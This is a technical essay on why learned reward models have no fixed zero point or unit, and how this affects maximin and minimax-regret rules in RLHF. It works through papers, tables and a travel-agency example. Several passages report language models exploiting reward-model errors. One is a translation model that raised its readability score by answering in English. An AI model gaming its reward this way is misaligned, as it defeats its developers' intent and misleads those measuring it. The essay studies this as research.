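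Suppose the travel agency asks past clients who wanted a rest to compare its packages in pairs. If 69 per cent prefer the beach to the city break, the fitted reward gap is log(0.69/0.31), or 0.8. If 77 per cent prefer the city break to the trek, that gap is 1.2. The gap between the beach and the trek should then be 2, so 88 per cent should prefer the beach. If the real share is different, no rewards fit all three comparisons exactly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the gaps implied by the choices must sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

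Rewards of 2, 1.2 and 0, which are one-fifth of A's original utilities, fit these choices. Choices by clients who wanted an adventure might similarly produce rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1.8 for B.

### A free constant for every prompt

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so 102, 101.2 and 100 fit the first group's choices just as well as 2, 1.2 and 0. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts. If r(x, y) fits the data, so does r(x, y) + C(x) for any function C.

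This matters only to someone choosing among responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest rewards. Subtracting from each reward the average reward of some reference responses to the same prompt left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale for all six open reward models they tested.

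Three of the six models had learned only from pairwise preferences, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points, so their constants carried some information about quality even though the training objective didn't require it. This may be because a single network scores all the prompts and can't set each constant separately. But the objective doesn't require two networks to learn the same constants.

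### The unit comes from the assumed noise

The Bradley–Terry model has a unit because it assumes a fixed scale for annotators' errors. Suppose an annotator perceives the gap between two rewards with a random error, drawn from a logistic distribution with scale s, and picks the response that seems better. The annotator then picks the first response with probability σ(gap/s). As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out, the Bradley–Terry model is the special case where s is 1.

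Doubling every reward while keeping s at 1 amounts to assuming that the annotators are more consistent.

| Comparison | Gap | Predicted share | Predicted share with all rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach over city | 0.8 | 69% | 83% |
| City over trek | 1.2 | 77% | 92% |
| Beach over trek | 2 | 88% | 98% |

If we double s as well, the predictions return to their original values. The choices therefore determine only the ratio of the rewards to the noise. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply each gap by a number β that represents the annotator's reliability. They note that multiplying all the rewards by c and dividing every β by c leaves the predictions unchanged. They fix the zero point and unit by centring the rewards on 0 and giving them a root-mean-square of 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which represents rewards by weights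 on several features, instead requires the weights to sum to 1.

With s at 1, one unit of reward is the gap at which annotators pick the better response 73 per cent of the time. The size of a fitted gap thus depends on how consistently annotators choose the better response. This works badly when annotators are inattentive or unanimous. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that if annotators respond to only a fraction β of every true gap, the fitted rewards are β times the true ones. If every client prefers the beach to the trek, a larger gap always fits the data better, so no finite gap fits best.

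Some rating scales have an explicit zero point and unit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) rates versions of a language model on a chess-style scale, where one reference version has a rating of 0 and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. It warns that ratings from separate fits can't be subtracted directly.

### What the two worst-case rules need

Suppose the agency now has one reward model for each group, with rewards of 2, 1.2 and 0 under A and 0, 0.8 and 1.8 under B. Maximin chooses the city break. But B's model could equally well have come out with 2 added to every reward, giving 2, 2.8 and 3.8, and maximin would then choose the beach. Since the added constants can differ between prompts, maximin might follow A's ranking for one client's request and B's for the next.

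Minimax regret chooses the city break in both cases, because separate shifts don't affect it. The constants also have no effect when the developer compares policies over many prompts, as long as the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. Regrets for the task in *Poolwise* would still depend on the constants, because its options include keeping responses to some prompts and dropping others.

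Minimax regret needs the two groups' answers to be about equally noisy. If the adventurous clients answered carelessly and preferred the trek to the beach only 67 per cent of the time, instead of 86 per cent, B's rewards would shrink to about 0 for the beach, 0.32 for the city break and 0.72 for the trek. The largest regrets would then be 0.72 for the beach, 0.8 for the city break and 2 for the trek, so the agency would recommend the beach. The careless group would lose influence even though its members want the trek as much as before.

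It is hard to check whether the noise is comparable. Shejole and colleagues can estimate annotators' relative reliability because they assume that all annotators judge the same items by the same rewards. If each group has its own rewards, the choices reveal only each group's reliability multiplied by its rewards, just as an expected-utility maximizer's choices reveal only credence multiplied by scale. Both groups could answer test questions that don't depend on taste, such as which of two summaries contains a factual error. Similar scores would be some evidence of similar care, but people who check facts carefully may still be hasty when choosing between holidays. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets the noise parameter as an annotator's commitment to the task, whereas comparing A and B requires interpreting differences in consistency as differences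 in how much is at stake.

### Inverse Reward Design and the need for a reference point

Researchers had run into the missing zero by 2017. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote a reward function for a training environment that omits something important. In the paper's example, the training map contains grass, dirt and a target, but the robot later encounters lava. Reward functions that penalize lava and ones that reward it lead to the same behaviour in training, so the robot should treat the designer's function only as evidence about the true one. It infers a probability distribution over reward functions, draws a sample of functions from it, and plans for the worst function in the sample.

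Each reward function is a list of weights w on features such as the type of terrain. A trajectory ξ with feature counts φ(ξ) has reward w·φ(ξ), the sum of the feature counts, each multiplied by its weight. The cautious plan maximizes the lowest value of w·φ(ξ) over the sampled weights.

This plan depends on how the designer encodes the features. Adding a fixed list φ₀ to the features of every trajectory adds w·φ₀ to every reward. This constant depends on w, so one change to the encoding shifts the rewards under each hypothesis by a different amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a choice between two actions in which the second action's features are all set to zero, so its reward is 0 under every w. The robot then takes the first action only if it is better under every sampled function. As with the travel agent's packages, a different shift could give the first action the same advantage.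 They conclude that "Rewards need a reference point", and compare three possible reference points.

| Reference point | Score of ξ under w | What the robot does when the weights disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, with features φ(s₀) | w·(φ(ξ) − φ(s₀)) | tries to stay where it is |
| Training feature counts φ̃, the average features that the designer's function produces in training | w·(φ(ξ) − φ̃) | tries to match its behaviour in training |
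| Other trajectories | w·φ(ξ) − log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ′)) dξ′ | picks a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every w |

The first two are shared anchors, since the reference scores 0 under every reward function in the sample. The third uses a different benchmark for each function. Its formula is closer to a smoothed maximum than to the expected reward across any trajectory, which is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce it. If the travel agent's three packages were the only trajectories, the benchmark would be 10.02 under A and 9.01 under B. These are almost exactly the best utilities, so the rule would be almost the same as minimax regret. If we divided all the utilities by 100, the benchmark would be close to the average utility plus log 3.

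In a preliminary comparison, the training feature counts performed best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like those it had taken before. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. Taking the worst case separately at each step, instead of once for the whole trajectory, made an even bigger difference. With a single worst case for the trajectory, one sampled function has to assign low reward to every type of terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain such a function.

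With these choices, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the designer's function literally. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, extended the method to let the robot ask a human questions as it encounters new environments. One version of its planner takes the lowest sampled reward in each state, so the zero point depends on how the features are encoded.

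### A penalty that lines up the constants

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met the same problem in reward models for text. They trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random starting points, and combined the scores in the hope that the models would make different errors. They noticed that if each model has its own constant C(x), the minimum and the median of the scores are meaningless. They therefore added a penalty to the training objective. Written as a loss to be minimized, the result is

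−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] + η·E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred, y⁻ is the other one, E is the average over the data and η is a small positive number.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the gap is 2, the rewards could be 2 and 0, or 102 and 100. With that gap, the penalty is zero only when the rewards are 1 and −1, so the penalty puts the zero point halfway between the two responses. When annotators compare several responses to a prompt, the zero point ends up near the responses' average reward. If clients compared all three packages equally often, a small penalty would give rewards of about 0.93, 0.13 and −1.07 under A, and −0.87, −0.07 and 0.93 under B. Maximin would then choose the city break, whatever constants the models would have had without the penalty.

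The penalty makes the minimum well defined by treating the average training response as equally good according to every model. That seems a reasonable convention for five models fitted to the same choices, since they all estimate one function. It is a much stronger assumption when the models represent groups with different tastes, because one group may like the average response and another may dislike it.

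The penalty also doesn't set the unit, which still depends on the Bradley–Terry noise. If one model in an ensemble is overconfident, the gaps between its rewards are too large, so it supplies too many of the lowest scores. The penalty helps on new prompts only if its effect carries over from the training data. It also pushes the average reward towards zero on every prompt, which removes the differences between prompts that were useful in *Poolwise*.

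Even with the constants aligned, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Of these, only the mean ranks responses to a prompt the same way when a different constant is added to each model's rewards. The ensembles were more robust than single models but didn't stop the language model from exploiting errors that all five reward models shared. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that when reward models are trained on ratings of individual responses, the ratings fix the constant.

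### Combining several reward models since 2025

Later work doesn't always state where its zero comes from. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several rules for combining an ensemble are cases or approximations of one formula. It gives a response the score

−β·log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is now the average over the models. The score approaches the mean reward as β grows and the minimum as β falls to 0. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

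Hahami and colleagues ask that the variance reflect real uncertainty, but they take the models' rewards as given. Adding a different constant to each model's rewards can make the variance large even if the models agree about every difference in reward between options, and it can also change which option is chosen. On the travel agent's original utilities with β = 5, the city break scores 4.9, the beach 2.8 and the trek 2.7. If we add 10 to B, the beach scores 10, the city break 8.5 and the trek 3.4.

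Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply essentially the same formula to disagreement among people. In their theoretical analysis, people rate responses on a bounded scale, which supplies a zero and a unit. Zou and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the ratings doesn't change the penalty for risk, which is useful because learned rewards often have no fixed zero. But this holds only if the same constant is added to every score. The penalty also depends on the unit. If the scores follow a normal distribution, doubling them quadruples the penalty.

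Other methods use the data to set the units. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With several reward functions, it usually adds the rewards together before this step, so the functions with the widest spread dominate. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a translation model on accuracy and on how easy the Japanese was to read. In one example, the model trained with ordinary GRPO got a readability score of 0.99 by writing English instead of Japanese.

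Ichihara and colleagues instead standardize each reward function before summing, and prove that separate affine rescalings then leave the ranking unchanged. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes rewards in a similar way. As with range normalization, the exchange rate between reward functions depends on which options are available, so adding the coach tour to the travel agent's menu again changes the choice from the city break to the trek.

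*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids this by calculating each reward function's mean and standard deviation once, from responses the language model produces before this training begins. This resembles normalizing over a fixed catalogue of holidays. The exchange rate doesn't change with each batch of responses, but it depends on the starting model.

### Groups with different preferences

The missing zero matters most when the worst-off hypothesis stands for a group of people. *MaxMin-RLHF*, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's average reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give the objective as choosing the policy π that maximizes

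min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y) − β·KL(π, π_ref)].

The last term penalizes π for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. It is the same for every group, so it can't align their rewards. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends partly on constants that the comparisons don't determine.

Mukherjee and colleagues improve the estimates for small groups by learning some features from everyone's data. When the minority supplied 1 per cent of the data in a task about film reviews, its average score rose from 0.59 to 0.69. The scores used for evaluation share a scale from 0 to 1, but the reward models are trained only on which response scored higher. Because the higher score always wins, the choices contain no noise that could set a unit, and the size of the fitted rewards depends on how easily the model can reproduce the choices.

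According to a lemma in the same paper, the group with the lowest reward also has the highest-entropy (most spread out) distribution over responses, where each group's distribution is proportional to π_ref·exp(r_u/β). This can't be true for every choice of constants added to the groups' rewards. Adding 100 to one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward, but it doesn't change that group's distribution, because it multiplies all the group's exponentials by the same factor.

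Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, subtract each group's past average from its rewards and divide by the group's past standard deviation. In their illustration, the majority's average is about 0.8 and the minority's is about 0.3, so a response worth 0.3 to the minority counts as average, just like one worth 0.8 to the majority. MaxMin-RLHF would treat the minority's low average as a reason to help it, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign that the minority's preferences are harder to satisfy and remove the difference between the averages. Comparisons within each group can't show which treatment is right. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the groups do share a zero, because the rewards measure things like correct predictions and overlap with a reference text.

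A third approach is to assume a scale openly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users have the same noise level. They study *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most

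(β/2)·(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, this is about 2.5. Distortion is a ratio, so like relative regret it needs a meaningful zero. If we added 100 to all the utilities, every method would have a distortion close to 1.

| Method | Zero | Unit | Does the paper say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | average of the compared responses | Bradley–Terry noise | zero only |
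| Hahami and colleagues | whatever each model has | whatever each model has | no |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | whatever each group's model has | Bradley–Terry noise, assumed equal across groups | no |
| Ichihara and colleagues | average of the sampled responses | their standard deviation | yes |
| *Quark Medical Alignment* | average before training | standard deviation before training | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | group's past average | group's past standard deviation | yes |
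| Gölz and colleagues, Brodkey and colleagues | bottom of an assumed 0–1 scale | length of that scale, with equal noise for all users | yes, as assumptions |

Brodkey and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't use utilities. A fixed alternative's margin in a group is how often members would prefer it to the trained policy, minus how often they would prefer the policy. With enough data, no alternative has a margin much above zero in any group. The margin has a natural zero at an even split, and its natural unit is a share of choices. But it measures how reliably people prefer something, so when they choose very consistently, a slight improvement counts for almost as much as a large one.

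## Does training against worst-case regret differ from training against worst-case value?

Most developers have one reward model and worry that its scores are wrong. A cautious developer can treat every set of scores close to the reward model's as a utility hypothesis and train the language model against the worst one. The worst hypothesis can be the one under which the language model's reward is lowest or the one under which its regret is largest, and the choice can change which responses the language model learns to give.

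### Three responses with uncertain rewards

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in three ways, which the reward model scores 2, 1 and 0. These scores are called *proxy rewards* because they stand in for the true rewards, and each may be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. A policy gives each response a probability.

The worst case for value lowers all three rewards by 1. Every policy then loses 1, so maximin ranks the policies as the proxy does. It chooses the same policy as maximizing the proxy, which puts all probability on the first response.

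That case is harmless under minimax regret, because the first response is still the best. Regret comes from errors that change the gaps between responses. The second response can beat the first by at most 1 (2 against 1), while the first can beat the second by at most 3 (3 against 0). If the policy chooses the first response with probability p and otherwise the second, its regret is p when the second is better by 1 and 3(1 − p) when the first is better by 3. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 3/4, where both are 0.75. The third response gets no probability, because moving any probability from it to the second would lower both regrets.

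Suppose instead that the sizes of the three errors add up to at most 2. In the worst case for value, the errors lower the most probable response's reward by 2, so a policy's worst-case value is its expected proxy reward minus twice its largest probability. This is 0 if the policy always gives the first response, 0.5 if it splits evenly between the first two, and 0.33 if it splits evenly between all three. Maximin therefore splits 50/50 between the first two, while minimax regret stays at 75/25. The table shows the true rewards when the errors favour one response as much as possible.

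| Favoured response | Errors of up to 1 each | Errors of 2 in total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 0, −1 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Second | 1, 2, −1 | 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |

In every row, the rewards in the last column are 1 higher than those in the middle column. The worst cases for regret differ only by a shift, so minimax regret makes the same choice for both kinds of error.

Maximin's choice also depends on the constant added to each candidate. With errors of up to 1 each, as before, we can shift each candidate so that the second response always scores 1. Preference comparisons can't distinguish the shifted candidates from the originals. But the first response can now score as little as 0 and the third as little as −2, so maximin always chooses the second response. Minimax regret still gives the 75/25 split.

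### Planning with regret before language models

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to plan with uncertain rewards. Their program is given only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. Fifty such rewards have 2⁵⁰ combinations of extreme values, too many to check one by one.

The program therefore starts with a short list of reward functions, each paired with a rival policy, and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that list. It then searches for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats until no function gives more regret. The search is slow, so exact answers were practical only for small problems. Maximin is easier to compute, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) reduces it to a single linear program when the list of reward functions is finite. Minimax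 regret over a finite list is almost as easy, since we can first find the best value under each function and measure regret from it. It becomes difficult when there is a continuous range of functions, each with its own best policy.

The program then narrows the bounds by asking the user yes-or-no questions about individual rewards. In 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, choosing questions to reduce regret led to a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then the total width of the bounds had fallen only to 67.8 per cent of its original value, so most of the uncertainty didn't matter for finding the optimal policy. Policies chosen by maximin did much worse under the true rewards. Except at the very start, the regret-based questions even led to better worst-case values than questions chosen for maximin.

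This comparison gives both rules the scale they need. The user can answer questions by comparing a sure outcome with a gamble on two others. If every gamble uses the same two reference outcomes, those outcomes set the zero and the unit for all the candidate reward functions. Maximin's poor results in this comparison can't come from arbitrary choices of zero or unit.

### A closed form for one prompt

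*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) shows that regret is much easier to handle when the choice is between complete responses to one prompt. The paper considers a population of users who may value the same response differently, and aims for the highest average reward. Averaging in this way assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same for every user.

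The developer doesn't know the distribution of users' rewards, but assumes that it lies within a distance δ of the proxy. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the rewards in one distribution would have to move, on average, to produce the other. A policy's expected reward depends only on the mean reward of each response, so the candidates reduce to lists of mean rewards within δ of the proxy's list. The policy must then minimize

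max over s of [max s_i − Σ π_i·s_i],

where s is a candidate list and π_i is the probability of response i. If the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt independently, the problem splits into one small problem per prompt. A language model can do this only approximately, because the same parameters produce its answers to every prompt.

When δ limits the total error, the largest regret is

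δ + max(r_i − δ·π_i) − Σ π_i·r_i,

where r_i is the proxy reward. The worst case adds all of δ to a single response, one with a high proxy reward and a low probability. In the example, this gives 2 + 0.5 − 1.75 = 0.75.

The best policy uses a threshold t. Each response except the top one gets probability (r_i − t)/δ if its proxy reward r_i is above t and zero otherwise, and the top response gets the rest. Usually t is set so that the amounts by which rewards exceed it add up to δ, but it is higher when spreading probability that widely would do more harm than good. In the example, δ is 2 and t is 0.5, because the two rewards above 0.5 exceed it by 1.5 and 0.5. The second response therefore gets 0.5/2, or 25 per cent.

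| Total error allowed | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 6 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 33%, 17% |

Both rules approach an even split of probability across responses as δ grows, but only minimax regret keeps giving more probability to responses with better scores. Wang and colleagues also prove that the regret-minimizing policy is the same whether the error on each response is limited to some amount or the total error is limited to twice that amount.

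Adding a constant to the proxy rewards doesn't change the formula's result, but rescaling them can if δ stays fixed, because δ is an amount of reward. If the reward model's scores were 4, 2 and 0 and δ stayed at 2, minimax regret would always choose the first response. If they were 1, 0.5 and 0, it would choose the responses with probabilities of about 58, 33 and 8 per cent. Both sets of scores rank the responses and their mixtures in the same order as the original scores.

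### When the proxy ranks the responses correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that minimax regret does at least as well as maximin when the proxy's ranking is correct, even if the sizes of the gaps are wrong. They assume that the total error is limited and that the true reward is an increasing function of the proxy reward.

The proof compares how the two policies distribute probability. Maximin divides it evenly among the top few responses. Minimax regret spreads it over the same number or fewer, and never gives a worse-scored response more than a better-scored one. For any j, minimax regret therefore gives the top j responses at least as much total probability as maximin does. If the true rewards in the example are 4, 1 and 0, the 75/25 minimax regret policy has an average reward of 3.25, compared with 2.5 for the 50/50 maximin policy.

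But when the ranking is correct, a policy that trusts the proxy completely earns 4, so the theorem compares two kinds of caution in a situation where neither is needed. The theorem also depends on the kind of error. If the limit applies to each response separately, maximin always follows the proxy and earns 4, while minimax regret earns 3.25.

A second argument covers proxies with the wrong ranking. Wang and colleagues bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy near the starting model. The maximin bound grows with the policy's reliance on responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. The minimax regret bound grows with the difference between the policy's reliance on such responses and its rivals'. Shared reliance cancels, so the second bound can be much smaller, though it isn't always.

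### From the formula to a training method

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so training has to use samples. Wang and colleagues modify GRPO by adding a bonus to the sampled responses' rewards before subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

The bonus follows from the formula for regret. The response with the largest r_i − δ·π_i determines the worst-case regret, so making that response more likely reduces the worst case. The *hard* version gives the whole bonus to the sampled response for which this quantity is largest. The true maximum may not be in the sample, so the *soft* version spreads the bonus over the sampled responses, giving more to those with larger values of this quantity. In the best version, δ also grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is likely to be less accurate farther from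 that point.

In the experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters, and the judge was a larger reward model. The two agreed on 85.7 per cent of 5,000 test pairs. They ran each method for 300 updates with each of five random seeds and recorded the highest average score from the judge on 512 held-out prompts.

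| Method | Peak gain according to the judge | Proxy's gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, soft, with growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Five reward models, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
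| InfoRM, which uses an information-based penalty | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The methods differed more with a weaker proxy, which agreed with the judge on 73.6 per cent of pairs. Their results were close when a stronger proxy agreed on 95.2 per cent, since there was little error left to guard against.

### What explains the gap between 1.43 and 0.79?

The soft method had advantages besides its use of regret. Wang and colleagues tried many settings for the regret methods but used a fixed δ for worst-case value. The hard method is probably the fairer comparison, and its 1.17 is still well above the 0.79 for worst-case value. But it is below both GRPO and PPO, so replacing worst-case value with worst-case regret wasn't enough to beat ordinary training.

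The judge was also not fully independent of the training. It never supplied rewards during training, but it labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy, and its scores guided the choice of settings. The judge is itself a learned model, so the results show how highly a second reward model scores each method's outputs, not how much people like them. A half-billion-parameter model is also tiny by current standards, and larger models may exploit different errors.

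Wang and colleagues also subtract the proxy's gain from the judge's and treat a smaller difference as a sign of less over-optimization. They measure both gains from the starting model, so the choice of zero point on either scale doesn't matter. The units still differ, so doubling all the proxy's scores would change the difference without changing any response.

None of the experiments tests shift invariance. Every candidate is the proxy plus an error, so adding a constant to the proxy shifts all the candidates equally, which changes neither rule's choice. GRPO would also remove the constant when it normalizes rewards. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and rewards of 102, 101 and 100 both become about 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

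Dividing by the spread also removes the unit, so 20, 10 and 0 also become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. But GRPO divides only after adding the bonus. A bonus of 1 for the second response turns 2, 1, 0 into 2, 2, 0, so the first two responses tie. The same bonus turns 20, 10, 0 into 20, 11, 0, which leaves the first response ahead by 9. Regret training therefore still depends on the proxy's unit, unlike plain GRPO.

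A direct test would add a different constant to each of several reward models, then compare training to maximize the lowest reward with training to minimize the largest regret. Wang and colleagues came closest with their set of five reward models, whose scores they combined by the mean, by the mean minus the variance and, as an extra check, by the minimum. But they standardized each model's scores first, which would remove an added constant, and they didn't try the largest regret across the five models.

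### Fixing the scale with a reference policy

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) keep worst-case value and restrict the candidates instead. They allow any true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy on the behaviour of a *reference policy*, such as the model before training. Every candidate must also have the same average M and standard deviation V on that behaviour.

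With three responses, this leaves very few candidates. Suppose the reference policy chooses the responses equally often, the proxy rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the correlation is 0.8. If M is 0 and V is 1, exactly two reward functions qualify.

| Response | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Second | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| Third | −0.56 | −1.40 |

Maximin chooses the first response with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.65. Minimax regret chooses the first response with probability about 0.88.

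Liu, Sun and Zheng note that M and V don't affect which policy is best. Every candidate shares them, so changing either rescales all the candidates equally. Doubling only the second candidate's rewards would raise the first response's share from 67 to 90 per cent under maximin and lower it from 88 to 79 per cent under minimax regret.

The shared average is the easier assumption to drop. Liu, Sun and Zheng prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy, and adding a different constant to each candidate utility function doesn't change that improvement. The bound still requires the candidates to share a unit. Assuming equal standard deviations means assuming that a typical difference between the reference policy's responses matters equally under every candidate, and a correlation gives no evidence about whether it does.

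Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in five settings, including one where a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward for text and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true one. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that relies on a single proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy. They calculated those worst cases using the same M and V for every candidate.

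### Reward changes that leave behaviour alone

An adversary can also waste effort on shifting every policy's total reward by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) studies *potential-based shaping*, which produces such shifts. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. Along any path, all these terms cancel except −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

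In theory, an adversary looking for the worst reward function gains nothing by switching between equivalent ones, but its estimates come from a limited number of trials, and random errors lead it to make such changes anyway. Liu, Summa and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to one representative from each family of equivalent reward functions. In a small grid world, an ordinary adversary spent a persistent share of its updates on irrelevant changes, and training against the restricted one led to a higher worst-case return.

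Related methods that remove the irrelevant part from the reward raised average returns by 9 to 108 per cent on eight control tasks and video games. On a walking task, the return fell from −188 to −260 as Liu, Summa and colleagues gradually put that part back, which supports their explanation.

The approach still uses maximin, so the choice of representative matters. In the toy example, an agent chooses between two actions whose rewards can each be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose these rewards are the agent's whole payoff.

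| How the candidates are recorded | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | indifferent | 50/50 |
| Second reward always 0 | second action | 50/50 |
| The two rewards always average 0 | 50/50 | 50/50 |

Liu, Summa and colleagues prove that the choice of representatives doesn't change the worst-case value, but only under the convention that Φ is 0 at the start, so that shaping adds nothing to any policy's total. This convention rules out exactly the shifts that can change maximin's choice. The limit on how far a candidate may be from the original reward is still measured in reward units.

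Minimax regret's choice is well defined without such a convention. But an adversary that estimates regret from samples could still drift in irrelevant directions, so removing those directions might help there too.

### Regret as a model of how people judge

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to change the assumption about what annotators compare. Its method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), has no set of reward hypotheses and no worst case.

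Suppose an annotator reads two unfinished solutions to a maths problem. Neither has earned any reward yet because neither has reached an answer, but one looks more promising. Kim and colleagues argue that people imagine how each solution will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. They therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret, so that an annotator usually prefers the step that comes closer to the best possible continuation. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data.

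Regret here cancels a shift for the same reason as in minimax regret. Many reward functions share an optimal policy, and their long-run values differ by a term β that can vary between partial solutions. The best achievable value and the value of the step taken both include β, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

The unit is still a choice. In RePO, it depends on a coefficient α, which sets how strongly training keeps the language model near its starting point. As with ordinary reward models, it also depends on how much noise the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.
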